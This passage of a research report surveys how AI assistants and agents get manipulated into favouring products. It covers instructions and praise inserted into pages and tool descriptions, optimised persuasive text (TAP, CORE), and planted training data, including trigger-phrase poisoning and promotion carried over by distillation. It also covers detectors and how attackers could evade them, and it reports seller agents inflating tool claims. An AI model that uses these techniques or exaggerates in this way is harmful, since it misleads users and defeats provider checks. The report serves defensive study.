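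The models in that study are more than two years old, and later ones are better at ignoring inserted instructions. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) compares two generations of Gemini on recommendation tasks. An inserted instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 86.5% to 40.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose slightly, from 92.5% to 97.0%. But a "bandwagon" cue, which appeals to what other people prefer, lowered the accuracy of both models by more than 20 percentage points.

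*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found a similar improvement in a simulated market where agents ordered meals and hired contractors for users. Some businesses put instructions in their descriptions, and others invented awards or reviews. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to a business that used instructions. Nothing the researchers tried, including invented awards, had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models can therefore resist false credentials, at least when they are as blatant as "#1 RATED".

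Providers can mark outside text, train models to put the user's instructions first, and look for text that human visitors cannot see. Nestaas and colleagues could not test such defences because the assistants they attacked were closed products. They expected the defences to miss pages that change the model's preferences without giving it instructions. In some of their tests, greeting the assistant by name and praising the product was enough to do this.

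### Tools that advertise to agents

An agent often has several tools that could do the same job, and a developer may earn money when the agent uses theirs. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under MCP and similar standards, each developer writes the tool description that the agent reads.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models two copies of the same tool, one with a sentence added to its description. The table shows how many times more often the models correctly used the edited copy than the original, averaged over both listing orders.

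| What the added sentence contained | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A command to call the tool whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| A claim that the tool is the most effective for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Both | 7.5 | 7.8 |

The claim alone had a larger effect than the command alone in both models. Even with a perfect filter for commands, GPT-4.1 would have chosen the edited copy more than four times as often, with no good reason to prefer it. Combining several kinds of edit raised the ratio above 11 for both models.

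In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested praise without commands or checkable facts. Typical phrases called a tool "world-class" or popular among developers. Four such phrases raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 43 with GPT-5.4-mini. Both are small models, and Wang calls the results provisional because independent raters have yet to check the phrases. In a less controlled experiment that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3, sales language made every model more likely to pick a tool, though the effect was smallest with Claude.

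Praise never led either small model to pick a tool that lacked the region or language the task needed. But with praise, GPT-5.4-nano picked a tool whose numerical limit was too low for the task in 51% of trials, up from 16% without it. The worst case was a request to handle a 300 MB file, where one tool accepted up to 2 GB and the other only 5 MB. The model chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

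Wang's figures also show why developers would keep praising their tools even if it gained them nothing in the end. Suppose two equally good tools split the picks evenly, and praise multiplies the odds of being picked by κ. If only one developer uses praise, its share is:

share = κ ÷ (κ + 1)

For GPT-5.4-nano, Wang estimates κ at about 23, which gives the praised tool 96% of the picks and its rival 4%. If the rival adds praise too, the split returns to 50/50. Adding praise therefore raises a tool's share by 46 percentage points whether or not the other developer does the same, but if both do it, neither gains share and both have paid for the writing. The estimate of κ is rough, and a real directory has more than two tools, but the incentive should be similar.

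Vendors can also have their own agents write the descriptions. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Toolflation*, using a market of real tools. They took ten tools that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram, and ran each one in advance to find out which questions it could answer. Seller agents then rewrote the tools' descriptions over 19 rounds. Their only goal was to get their tool selected more often, and their instructions didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. Buyer agents chose tools from the descriptions alone.

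The sellers claimed more and more with all five models that Tang and colleagues tested. With four of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the added claims were true, and buyers found their answers about as often as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the claims had no support in the sample output that the seller had seen. The sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly took the first one listed. The buyers' success rate on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. Buyers picked one tool that could answer none of the questions, a database of seller contacts, because its seller described it as a product scraper.

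Adding a one-sentence instruction to claim only what their tool returns kept the Gemini seller agents' exaggeration mild. But the vendor writes the seller agent's instructions and gains from leaving that sentence out.

The registry, the directory that lists the tools, is the natural place for a defence. Checking for malicious code is not enough, because the code may be harmless. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes preference manipulation as an attack on the selection process that does not change the tool. Reviewing the descriptions, as is done for Anthropic's directory, addresses the problem more directly, but a claim such as "world-class" would be hard to reject under rules against hidden instructions and inaccurate descriptions.

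Wang therefore proposes that registries show agents a tool's capabilities and limits in fixed fields, keep the sales text for human readers and shuffle the order of the list. On tasks that depended on a numeric limit, GPT-5.4-nano picked the right tool 49% of the time from descriptions with praise, 84% from descriptions without praise and 88% from fields alone, so the fields helped mainly by reducing the influence of sales language. Order also mattered, as both small models favored the first of two identical listings by about 72 points.

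A developer can still put a false number in a field. Tang and colleagues suggest that the platform, which sees the tools run, could publish its own record of what each tool returned beside that tool's description. No registry has tried this in the experiments described here. The approach suits tools whose output a program can check.

### Agents that shop

A shopping agent reads product listings and picks one for its user. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. They fitted a standard model of choice, in which the agent gives every product a score U and picks product j with probability:

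P(j) = e^U(j) ÷ (sum of e^U over all eight products)

If two products are identical except that one has a score higher by 1, the agent is about 2.7 (e) times as likely to pick it. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.22 to a product's score, which makes the agent 3.4 times as likely to choose the product there as directly below. The factor was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. A shop that sells its best positions can therefore sell influence over the agent even if the product's seller writes nothing, and the agent's provider receives none of the money.

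All three models penalised products with a "Sponsored" tag. In Wang's looser experiment, the same label cut the share of picks going to the sales-heavy tool by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models. The labelled drug advertisements in Shryock's report still won choices, but the comparison there was with no advertisement at all. An agent can only penalise payments it can detect, so the penalty gives sellers a reason to hide them, for example by paying for an unlabelled article.

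Sellers can also tailor their product descriptions to shopping agents. Allouah and colleagues gave a separate model data on competitors' sales and had it rewrite a product's description once. The product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping model. Only about a quarter of the rewrites produced a clear gain, so a seller would have to test them, but testing them on a model is cheap.

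A percentage of picks is hard to translate into harm to the user. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) offers a more practical measure by varying the price until it exactly offsets the seller's cue. If an agent is equally likely to choose a $100 boot marked "bestseller" and the same boot unmarked at $93, the label is worth $7 to the seller and costs the user up to $7.

How quickly an offer arrives can matter more than any wording. In the market that Bansal and colleagues simulated, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. A business could gain more from a faster server than from better food. A text filter would not detect this, but the marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and release them together.

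### Why persuasive claims still get through

Separating instructions from information determines who may give the model orders. A seller's statement that a boot weighs 390 grams is information, but it can still sway the assistant's choice. If the user wants a light boot, the assistant has to read that statement, and the seller may be the only source for it. A filter that removed everything that could sway the choice would remove the facts the choice depends on.

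A product claim can also influence an assistant by resembling the user's question. Nestaas and colleagues had users ask for the best camera. When a page called its product the best camera to buy, that product was the only one named in 36% of answers, compared with 0% to 9% for other wordings. Search engines have long encouraged website owners to use the same words as their customers. The researchers saw no clear point at which this becomes an attack, because defining one might require checking whether each claim is true.

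A general warning to the model does not replace checking tools' claims. When Wang told agents that some of the tools came from commercial partners, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the sales-heavy tool noticeably less often, by 12 points. The warning did not identify which claims were wrong, so the agents had little to act on.

The defences that work against a false claim rely on somebody who can check it. If an assistant asks whether to remember that its user prefers Tarnfell boots, the user knows whether that is true. A registry can run a tool and see whether it returns a bestseller rank. But neither can tell whether Tarnfell's boots outlast a rival's. An assistant that cannot test the boots has to judge such a claim by how the text is written and who published it, or limit how much any one source can affect the answer.

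## Promotion absorbed during training

An assistant can favour a brand without reading any page, saved memory or tool description, because the preference may already be in the model's weights. Developers set the weights in stages. Pretraining uses trillions of words, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of example questions and answers to turn the model into an assistant. Many developers add preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

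A brand can gain at any of these stages without anyone intending it, because people have written a lot about it. Planting means deliberately publishing text, or slipping examples into the fine-tuning data, to change what a future model recommends. The two overlap somewhat, since ordinary text about Nike includes decades of Nike's own marketing.

### Preferences that nobody planted

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 shopping questions based on real Italian search terms to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. A brand that people google ten times as often appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with web search off, and 0.89 more with it on. Web search did not reduce the advantage of popular brands, perhaps because the models rely on their weights even when they search, or because the web favours the same brands.

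Famous brands may also just be better, so the researchers ran a second experiment with search off. They gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. That page ranked higher under its real brand (3.21 on average) than under an invented one (3.65). Swapping in a more famous real brand rather than a less famous one made no significant difference, so the effect here came from the brand being real rather than popular. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports a stronger effect. Three models chose between one real skincare brand and nine invented ones that differed only in name, and they recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. This preference gives users some protection against invented brands but also disadvantages honest newcomers.

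Familiarity alone doesn't explain which brands models choose, though. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) questioned 102 models about 42 product categories. The models mostly said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but mostly chose Brooks when asked to recommend some and then pick one. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories, with Firefox replacing Chrome and Singapore Airlines replacing Delta. The brand a model named first still made its list of recommendations 83% of the time, but was its final pick only 31% of the time. A study that counts mentions, as Monaco and colleagues did, will therefore find an advantage for market leaders that may not appear when a shopper asks for a single brand.

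Parikh then looked at three open model families whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. Preference optimization raised the probability of the picked brand over the named one by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet in 260,000 of the answer pairs used to train one family, he found only three in which the answer marked as better responded to a request for advice by naming the picked brand. He suspects that the models used as judges passed on their own preferences. In the one family where GPT-4o had rated all the answers, preference optimization moved picks towards the brands GPT-4o favours by 8 points. This evidence is partial, but it suggests that a model can acquire a brand preference from data that hardly mentions brands.

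When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models in the study named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. Refusing advertisers' money does not remove this kind of bias toward a model's maker. However, models do not always favor their makers. Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

### Brand names in the assistant's own searches

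The weights can also influence which pages an assistant reads. In August 2026 Mohanadasan, a search consultant, published the search queries that ChatGPT had sent to his browser along with its answers (*ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*). When he asked for the best AI note-taking app without naming any, ChatGPT's first query included Granola, Notion AI, Otter and four other products. It then searched several of their websites one at a time. In 21 of 27 conversations, ChatGPT included brands he hadn't mentioned in its first query, before it had fetched any pages.

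Brands that appeared in a query reached the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands whose pages ChatGPT only fetched. A brand strongly represented in the model's weights is likely to turn up in both the query and the answer, so this doesn't show that being in the query caused the mention. All the data came from one account in Dubai, mostly from questions about software, and some queries reflected the user's location. Mohanadasan also sells search optimization services. PPC Land reports that he later revised the article's title after further tests showed that brands missing from the queries could still be recommended.

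A larger sample gives a much lower rate than Mohanadasan's. The marketing vendor Genezio collected 220,000 sets of ChatGPT search queries, matched 40,000 of them to the prompts behind them, and reports that ChatGPT added a brand the user had not mentioned in 11.9% of cases. Mohanadasan's figure is probably higher because he mostly asked for the best product of some kind and counted only first queries. Monaco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in GPT-5.5 without relying on one person's account. Among the travel brands in its answers, 45% of the most popular fifth were already in its first search, compared with 7% of the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were only 8% and 1%. A little-known company can publish an excellent page and still be overlooked because the assistant searched for its rivals by name.

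### Planting text for pretraining

The best-known experiment on planted training data tested how many documents an attacker needs to make a model write gibberish; it did not involve promotion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on ordinary text plus 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Each planted document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then a string of random words. With 100 planted documents, no model reliably learned to write gibberish after the trigger phrase. With 250, models of every size learned to do so, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These models still behaved normally when the trigger phrase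 was absent.

The team also trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, and to comply with harmful requests. None of these experiments made a model prefer a product. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Another reason for doubt is that a made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, whereas a planted claim about Boeing has to compete with everything else people have written about the company.

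Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested whether planted training text could make models prefer one brand over another, such as HP printers over Epson. They made up conversations that always favoured one brand and planted them in the training text, where they accounted for 0.1% of the total. Models with up to 7 billion weights still tended to favour those brands after fine-tuning and preference optimization.

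The most direct recent test is less encouraging for a would-be promoter. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short exchanges favouring Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then checked how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the planted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, when planted text made up 0.1% of the training data.

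| Model size (weights) | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. In the largest model, it removed the effect entirely when the planted text had no labels marking it as a conversation. Even that model is tiny by current standards, and the two studies used different fine-tuning data, so they don't show how much of the effect would survive the much longer training of a commercial assistant.

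The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues tested is roughly comparable to the one in the gibberish experiment. It was 0.001% of the training data, or about 520,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the 1.3-billion-weight model. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens and reliably planted a gibberish response. Graf and colleagues' dose moved company preference by only 11 points before fine-tuning and 2 points after it. The 250-document figure is therefore a poor guide to how much text it takes to change a model's recommendations.

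### Planting examples in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach, but planting a promotion takes far less of it. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that bribes some of the contractors who write example answers. The researchers added 25 promotional examples for an invented firm, Gibble, to a set of 10,000. The trained model mentioned Gibble in 69.4% of its summaries of product reviews and never in other tasks.

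A smaller model trained on the first one's answers mentioned Gibble in 76.9% of its summaries, although nobody had tampered with its training directly. In one case it summarised a complaint about broken glass, then suggested looking for alternatives on "Gibble Shopping". A developer that trains on answers from another company's model can therefore inherit a promotion that neither company agreed to. Both models did about as well as clean ones on general knowledge tests, so routine quality checks would not have detected the promotion.

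Image generators are vulnerable to the same trick. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) describes fine-tuning one on Pepsi pictures captioned only "cola". After a few passes through the data, most of the cola pictures it generated had a logo resembling Pepsi's.

All of these are laboratory demonstrations on models the researchers trained themselves. They show that planting promotion can work, but not that anyone has done it to a commercial assistant.

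### Finding out where a preference came from

The easiest check is to ask the same questions with search on and off. If an assistant names Tarnfell equally often either way, the pages it retrieves are probably not the main cause. The tester has to confirm that the assistant searched when search was on. With search available, Gemini used it in only 44% of Monaco and colleagues' calls, and Claude Opus 5.5 used it for none of Parikh's 42 categories. A preference that remains with search off could come from honest reviews, a planted campaign or a judge model's bias.

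Comparing model versions can narrow this down. If Tarnfell began a campaign in March, a model trained on text up to February can't have absorbed it. But a newer version differs in many other ways, so a tester should also track similar brands that ran no campaign. Suppose Tarnfell's share of recommendations rises from 10% to 18% between versions, while the other brands' share rises from 10% to 15%. Only 3 of the 8 points could then be due to the campaign, and a real improvement in the boots might account for those. Copies saved during training would give a finer timeline, but developers rarely release them. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that planted false facts changed a model's answers abruptly between one saved copy and the next.

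If the training data is public, anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the training data of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its index sorts every position in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text alphabetically by the words that follow, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For each answer, it takes about 4.5 seconds to find the longest passages that match the training data word for word, keep the most distinctive ones and show the documents they appear in.

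If OLMo repeated a slogan from a Tarnfell press release, the tool would probably find it. The tool's developers warn that a match doesn't prove the document caused the answer, and the tool can miss a reworded claim. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this with computer code, where renaming the variables was enough to break up the longer matches. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out the training data as the cause either, since Parikh found almost no brand recommendations in the data that shifted his models' picks.

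Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how much an answer's probability would change if a training document had counted slightly more or less:

influence of a document ≈ (how the answer's probability responds to each weight) × (inverse curvature of the training loss) × (how the document pushes each weight)

The training loss measures the model's prediction errors, and its curvature describes how changes to different weights reinforce or offset each other. A full table of the curvature has a row and a column for every weight, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. The last term must also be computed for every suspected document. Liu, Blanton and colleagues call the method intractable for trillions of tokens. Newer approximations can handle large models, but *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*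 (2026) cites a comparison in which no method was best at every task.

Some researchers look inside the model instead. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains one language model to describe the internal activity of another. Given the difference in a model's activity before and after fine-tuning, the describing model identified risky financial advice in the training data, even though the prompt was harmless. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also compares a suspect model's activity with that of a clean one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adjusts a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples until the hidden behaviour surfaces. This method does not require knowing what triggers the behaviour.

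The risky financial advice seems to be the closest this work has come to a commercial case. Chaudhari and colleagues looked at word probabilities in their own planted model and found "Gibble" regularly among its 64 most likely next words, but never among the clean model's. However, they knew which name to look for. An auditor who didn't would find many brands with high probabilities, nearly all for innocent reasons.

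For closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT, outsiders have neither the training data nor the weights, and they have no clean copy of the model, trained without the promotional text, for comparison. They can show that an assistant favours a brand even when it doesn't search the web, and perhaps that the preference appeared with a particular version, but they can rarely show why. The provider could investigate much further, but if the text was planted before pretraining, even the provider has no clean copy unless it pays to train one.

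### What data filtering can remove

Developers filter web text before training on it, and this already stops a great deal of planted material, though mostly by accident. Graf and colleagues estimated how many attempts to plant a comment on a random web page would end in the training data of an open model:

3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the filters ≈ 0.13%

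At that rate, getting 250 planted pages into the data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate comes from simulated comments and one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter filters. None of the automated banner advertising got through, because the crawler doesn't save an advertisement's text as part of the page. It does save the text of a paid article, which is the main text of its page, so a paid article probably has a better chance than a comment.

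The filters remove spam, text in the wrong language and pages that look badly written, but they don't specifically target fluent recommendations. Planted comments were about as likely to pass as ordinary ones. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training, which removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about companies.

Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing saved copies of a page to spot text added later. These measures would make mass commenting less effective, but some honest customer reviews would also count for less. They would do little about a paid article in a respected magazine.

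Fine-tuning data is small enough for people to check by hand, but the planted examples in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment got past filters for unusual text, bias detectors and language models acting as reviewers. A single friendly mention of a shop looks harmless, but it is suspicious for 25 examples to mention the same unknown shop. A developer could find this pattern by counting brand names across the whole set and asking which contractors wrote the examples.

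## Detecting promotional manipulation in the text of pages and answers

Data filters act long before a user asks a question, but a provider can also check a page just before the assistant reads it, or check the answer before the user sees it. Most of these checks use a text detector, a program that scores a passage. The provider chooses a threshold and flags every passage that scores above it. The detector's false-positive rate is the share of honest passages that it flags.

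### Word lists, perplexity and judges

The simplest detector looks for promotional words. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of 24 words and 54 phrases, such as "best", "ensure" and "top choice". A single match triggers a flag, so there is no threshold to adjust. The list would flag an honest page that says a boot's laces "ensure a snug fit" but miss a paid one that says the boot "outlasts every rival". It flagged about 6% of unedited descriptions across five datasets, but 20% in a dataset that included news and debate articles.

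Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln P(token | earlier tokens))

If every token had a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30, as if the model were guessing among 30 equally likely tokens at each step. Garbled text scores much higher. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a perplexity of around 30 for ordinary product text and 1,000 to 2,000 for token strings that a computer search had tuned to raise a product's rank. Their method, CORE, worked best in the test of 80 invented brands. When it wrote fake customer reviews instead, the perplexity stayed close to that of ordinary text.

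Fluent promotional text passes this check because a language model usually wrote it, which makes it easy for another model to predict. In *GEO-BENCH*, every fluent method that raised rankings appreciably also made the descriptions easier to predict, on average, than the originals. A strict perplexity filter would therefore tend to flag an honest seller's clumsy description before a polished rewrite.

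An LLM judge is a language model instructed to assess a text. Nimase and colleagues used one, Qwen2.5-14B, to assess whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They used its probability of answering "Yes" as the score. A judge can recognise "outlasts every rival" in a boot's description as a sales claim without having the phrase on a list. But it can't determine whether the claim is true, and sellers can try to manipulate the judge through the text it assesses.

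### Good separation, weak filtering

Earlier studies of rank manipulation each used their own products, prompt and ranking model, so their results were hard to compare. Nimase and colleagues put 15 methods through one protocol. They took 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and used every item once as the target, for 729 targets in all. A method could change only the target's description. A language model (Llama-3.1-8B in the main test) then ranked the list in ten shuffled orders, and the researchers compared the target's median rank before and after the change:

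rank gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items in the list − 1)

On a ten-item list, a gain of 0.1 is a rise of about one place.

Three of the methods used the ranking model's weights to search for a string of tokens to append. Two had a language model write a persuasive addition. One of these made a single attempt, while the other, TAP, tested many candidates on the ranking model and built on the best. The other ten methods rewrote the whole description in a set style, such as one with added statistics or an authoritative tone, without querying the ranking model.

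The table shows results for some of these methods. Separation is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen edited description above a randomly chosen original, so guessing would give 0.5. The next column gives the share of edits the judge flags at a threshold where it also flags 6% of originals. The last two columns show how much gain remains after every flagged edit is reverted.

| Method | Rank gain | Separation | Flagged by the judge | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after judge and word list |
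|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank (tuned string) | 0.031 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| TAP, written by Llama | 0.179 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| TAP, written by Qwen | 0.177 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Rewrite combining all styles | 0.125 | 0.91 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.98 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 0.96 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.72 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |

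The judge does well on separation, scoring at least 0.70 for every method with a gain of at least 0.05. But separation summarises all possible thresholds, and a working filter uses only one. Edited descriptions can usually outscore the originals and still fall below the few highest-scoring originals, which determine where a strict threshold has to go. The judge can therefore reach a separation of 0.88 on the TAP text written by Qwen but flag only 22% of it. The judge was also the same Qwen model that wrote that text, so it may be worse at detecting its own style, though this is a guess because the study used only one judge.

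The share of edits flagged can differ from the share of gain removed. The judge flagged 31% of the rewrites that combined all styles but removed only 14% of their gain, because most of the flagged ones hadn't moved the product up. For rewrites with added quotations, the two shares were close, at 76% and 81%. The word list flagged a different set, including 74% of the combined rewrites but only 19% of those with added statistics. Using both filters helped a good deal, but it also flagged 10% of originals, and the TAP text written by Qwen still kept nearly half its gain.

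The tuned strings were a smaller threat. Their perplexity was 1.6 to 9 times that of the original descriptions, a difference that a perplexity filter can look for, and they gained at most 0.031 when the attacker did not know the ranking prompt. TAP needed no access to the weights. With only feedback from the ranking model, it gained 0.179, compared with 0.053 for a single attempt by the same writer. A seller can get this kind of feedback with an ordinary account on an AI service.

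A threshold that suits one shop may be badly wrong for another. When Nimase and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a 5% false-positive rate on four of their datasets and applied it to the fifth, the judge wrongly flagged 43% of the originals. The exact figure is uncertain because that dataset has only 30 products. However, a provider that filters the whole web would meet far more varied text.

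An attack's measured gain can depend heavily on the script used to evaluate it. The same StealthRank texts had an average gain of 0.25 under the evaluation script that came with the method and 0.05 under the shared protocol. The two scripts differ in how they format the prompt and product list, word the query, and handle product order. Nimase and colleagues didn't test these differences one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but gains from different studies shouldn't be compared unless the studies used the same script.

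### Scoring persuasion devices

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini as a judge to score each text from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices. The judge is also given examples of ordinary uses of these devices that should score low.

| Device | Ordinary use | Manipulative use |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | One plain safety certification | A stack of certifications and expert endorsements |
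| Social proof | A star rating and the number of ratings | A claim that everyone is switching to the product |
| Scarcity and urgency | The shipping time | Pressure to buy before the last few are gone |
| Comparative claims | A neutral comparison of specifications | Running down a named competitor |
| Narrative purposiveness | A description of features | Step-by-step reasoning that ends in a verdict to buy |

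SCI-Defense then combines the scores, where m is the highest of the five:

score = the larger of (weighted average of the five) and (0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65))

The second term applies only when m is at least 0.65, and the system flags texts that score 0.55 or more. The judge gives scores in steps of 0.1. If the strongest device scores 0.7, the text scores 0.53 and passes. If it scores 0.8, the text scores 0.59 and is flagged. In practice, the system therefore flags a text when any single device reaches 0.8. This helps the seller, because the platform can name the device behind a flag and the seller can dispute it. Two further checks, for garbled strings and for text that inflates its relevance to the query, did not improve detection in the main test.

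Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on attacks from CORE. Each attack added an argument or a first-person review to a product's listing, and CORE repeatedly revised this text based on the product's rank. Jin and colleagues report that the best versions moved the last-ranked of ten products into the top three 86.6% of the time, averaged over four models including GPT-4o and Claude 4. One attack in Yu and colleagues' test moved a car engine hose from tenth place to first. Its invented reviewer claimed to have tried several hoses, listed the faults of named competitors and ended with a recommendation. The judge scored it 0.9 for narrative purposiveness and 0.8 for comparative claims.

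The full test had 5,754 honest texts and 1,152 attacks, half arguments and half reviews. SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the honest texts. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed their target into the top three. In a smaller test, rewriting or shortening every listing before ranking stopped a similar share of attacks, but it did more harm to honest sellers. Between 4.0% and 4.5% of honest items lost a top-three place this way, whereas SCI-Defense displaced only 0.6%.

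Nearly all of that success came from Amazon listings, where the system caught 98% of the arguments and every review. On web pages, it caught 50% of the arguments and 77% of the reviews. Arguments for informational pages sound less like sales pitches, so they use the devices less forcefully. The web test covered only 96 queries, but assistants mostly read open web pages when they search.

CORE's texts are also long. The median attacked listing had 4,444 characters, against 1,240 for an honest one, and a simple length limit caught 87% of the arguments and 80% of the reviews at about the same false-positive rate. To test whether SCI-Defense was only detecting length, Yu and colleagues trimmed some attacks to the length of an honest listing. The length check then did no better than chance, while the judge still tended to score the attacks higher than honest text. But 172 of the 197 successful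 trimmed attacks escaped the filter. Trimming also made the attacks less effective, as they reached the top three in at most 19% of cases, down from 51%. A detector that sellers can evade may therefore still be useful if evading it weakens their text.

### Why the two results differ

SCI-Defense caught far more attacks than the judge in *GEO-BENCH* while flagging fewer honest texts, so the choice of threshold can't explain the gap. Much of the gap comes from the attacks, because CORE's texts contain open arguments for a product, which the SCI-Defense rubric checks for. Without the rubric's score for narrative purposiveness, detection fell to 59% for arguments and 40% for reviews.

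Yu and colleagues also ran their system on several rewriting styles from *GEO-BENCH*, where it lost most of its advantage. It flagged 70% of rewrites with invented quotations, but only 13% with added citations, 3% with added statistics and 2% with an authoritative tone. Both studies found that a confident tone mostly goes undetected. Their results differ on added statistics, which the *GEO-BENCH* judge flagged in 74% of cases, probably because its question was broader and its threshold looser. The SCI-Defense judge is designed to ignore whether a claim is true or relevant, because honest listings also contain many numbers.

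The high detection rates also come from a favourable test. *SCI-Defense* has four authors, three of whom had worked on CORE, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts. GPT-4o made the same decision on 98.9% of a sample, but it belongs to the same model family. TopCited.ai, one of the authors' affiliations, already uses the system in production, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

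Neither study tested an attacker who optimised text against the detector. TAP and CORE revised their text according to its rank, with no information about whether a judge would flag it. Yu and colleagues did try some texts that avoid open persuasion. Their system caught 26% of those that gently blended several devices, and under 1% of those that listed every conceivable use for a product. They leave a full test against an informed attacker to future work. The paper prints the judge's entire prompt, so a seller could run it and keep revising until no device scored above 0.7, much as CORE revises until the product rises. The published detection rates probably overstate what either judge would catch once sellers did this. Both judges are small models from 2024. Newer models may detect more, but sellers can use them too.

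### How many flagged pages are manipulated

In the earlier example of 10,000 pages about boots, more than half of the flagged pages were honest. The result depends on how common manipulation is as well as on the detector. If p is the share of all pages that are manipulated, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

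The table applies this to 10,000 pages, using SCI-Defense's results on CORE's arguments (89.6% and 1.2%) and the *GEO-BENCH* judge's results on the TAP text written by Qwen (22% and 6%).

| Detector | Manipulated pages | Manipulated pages flagged | Honest pages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Defense | 200 (2%) | 179 | 118 | 60% |
| SCI-Defense | 2,000 (20%) | 1,792 | 96 | 95% |
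| *GEO-BENCH* judge | 200 (2%) | 44 | 588 | 7% |
| *GEO-BENCH* judge | 2,000 (20%) | 440 | 480 | 48% |

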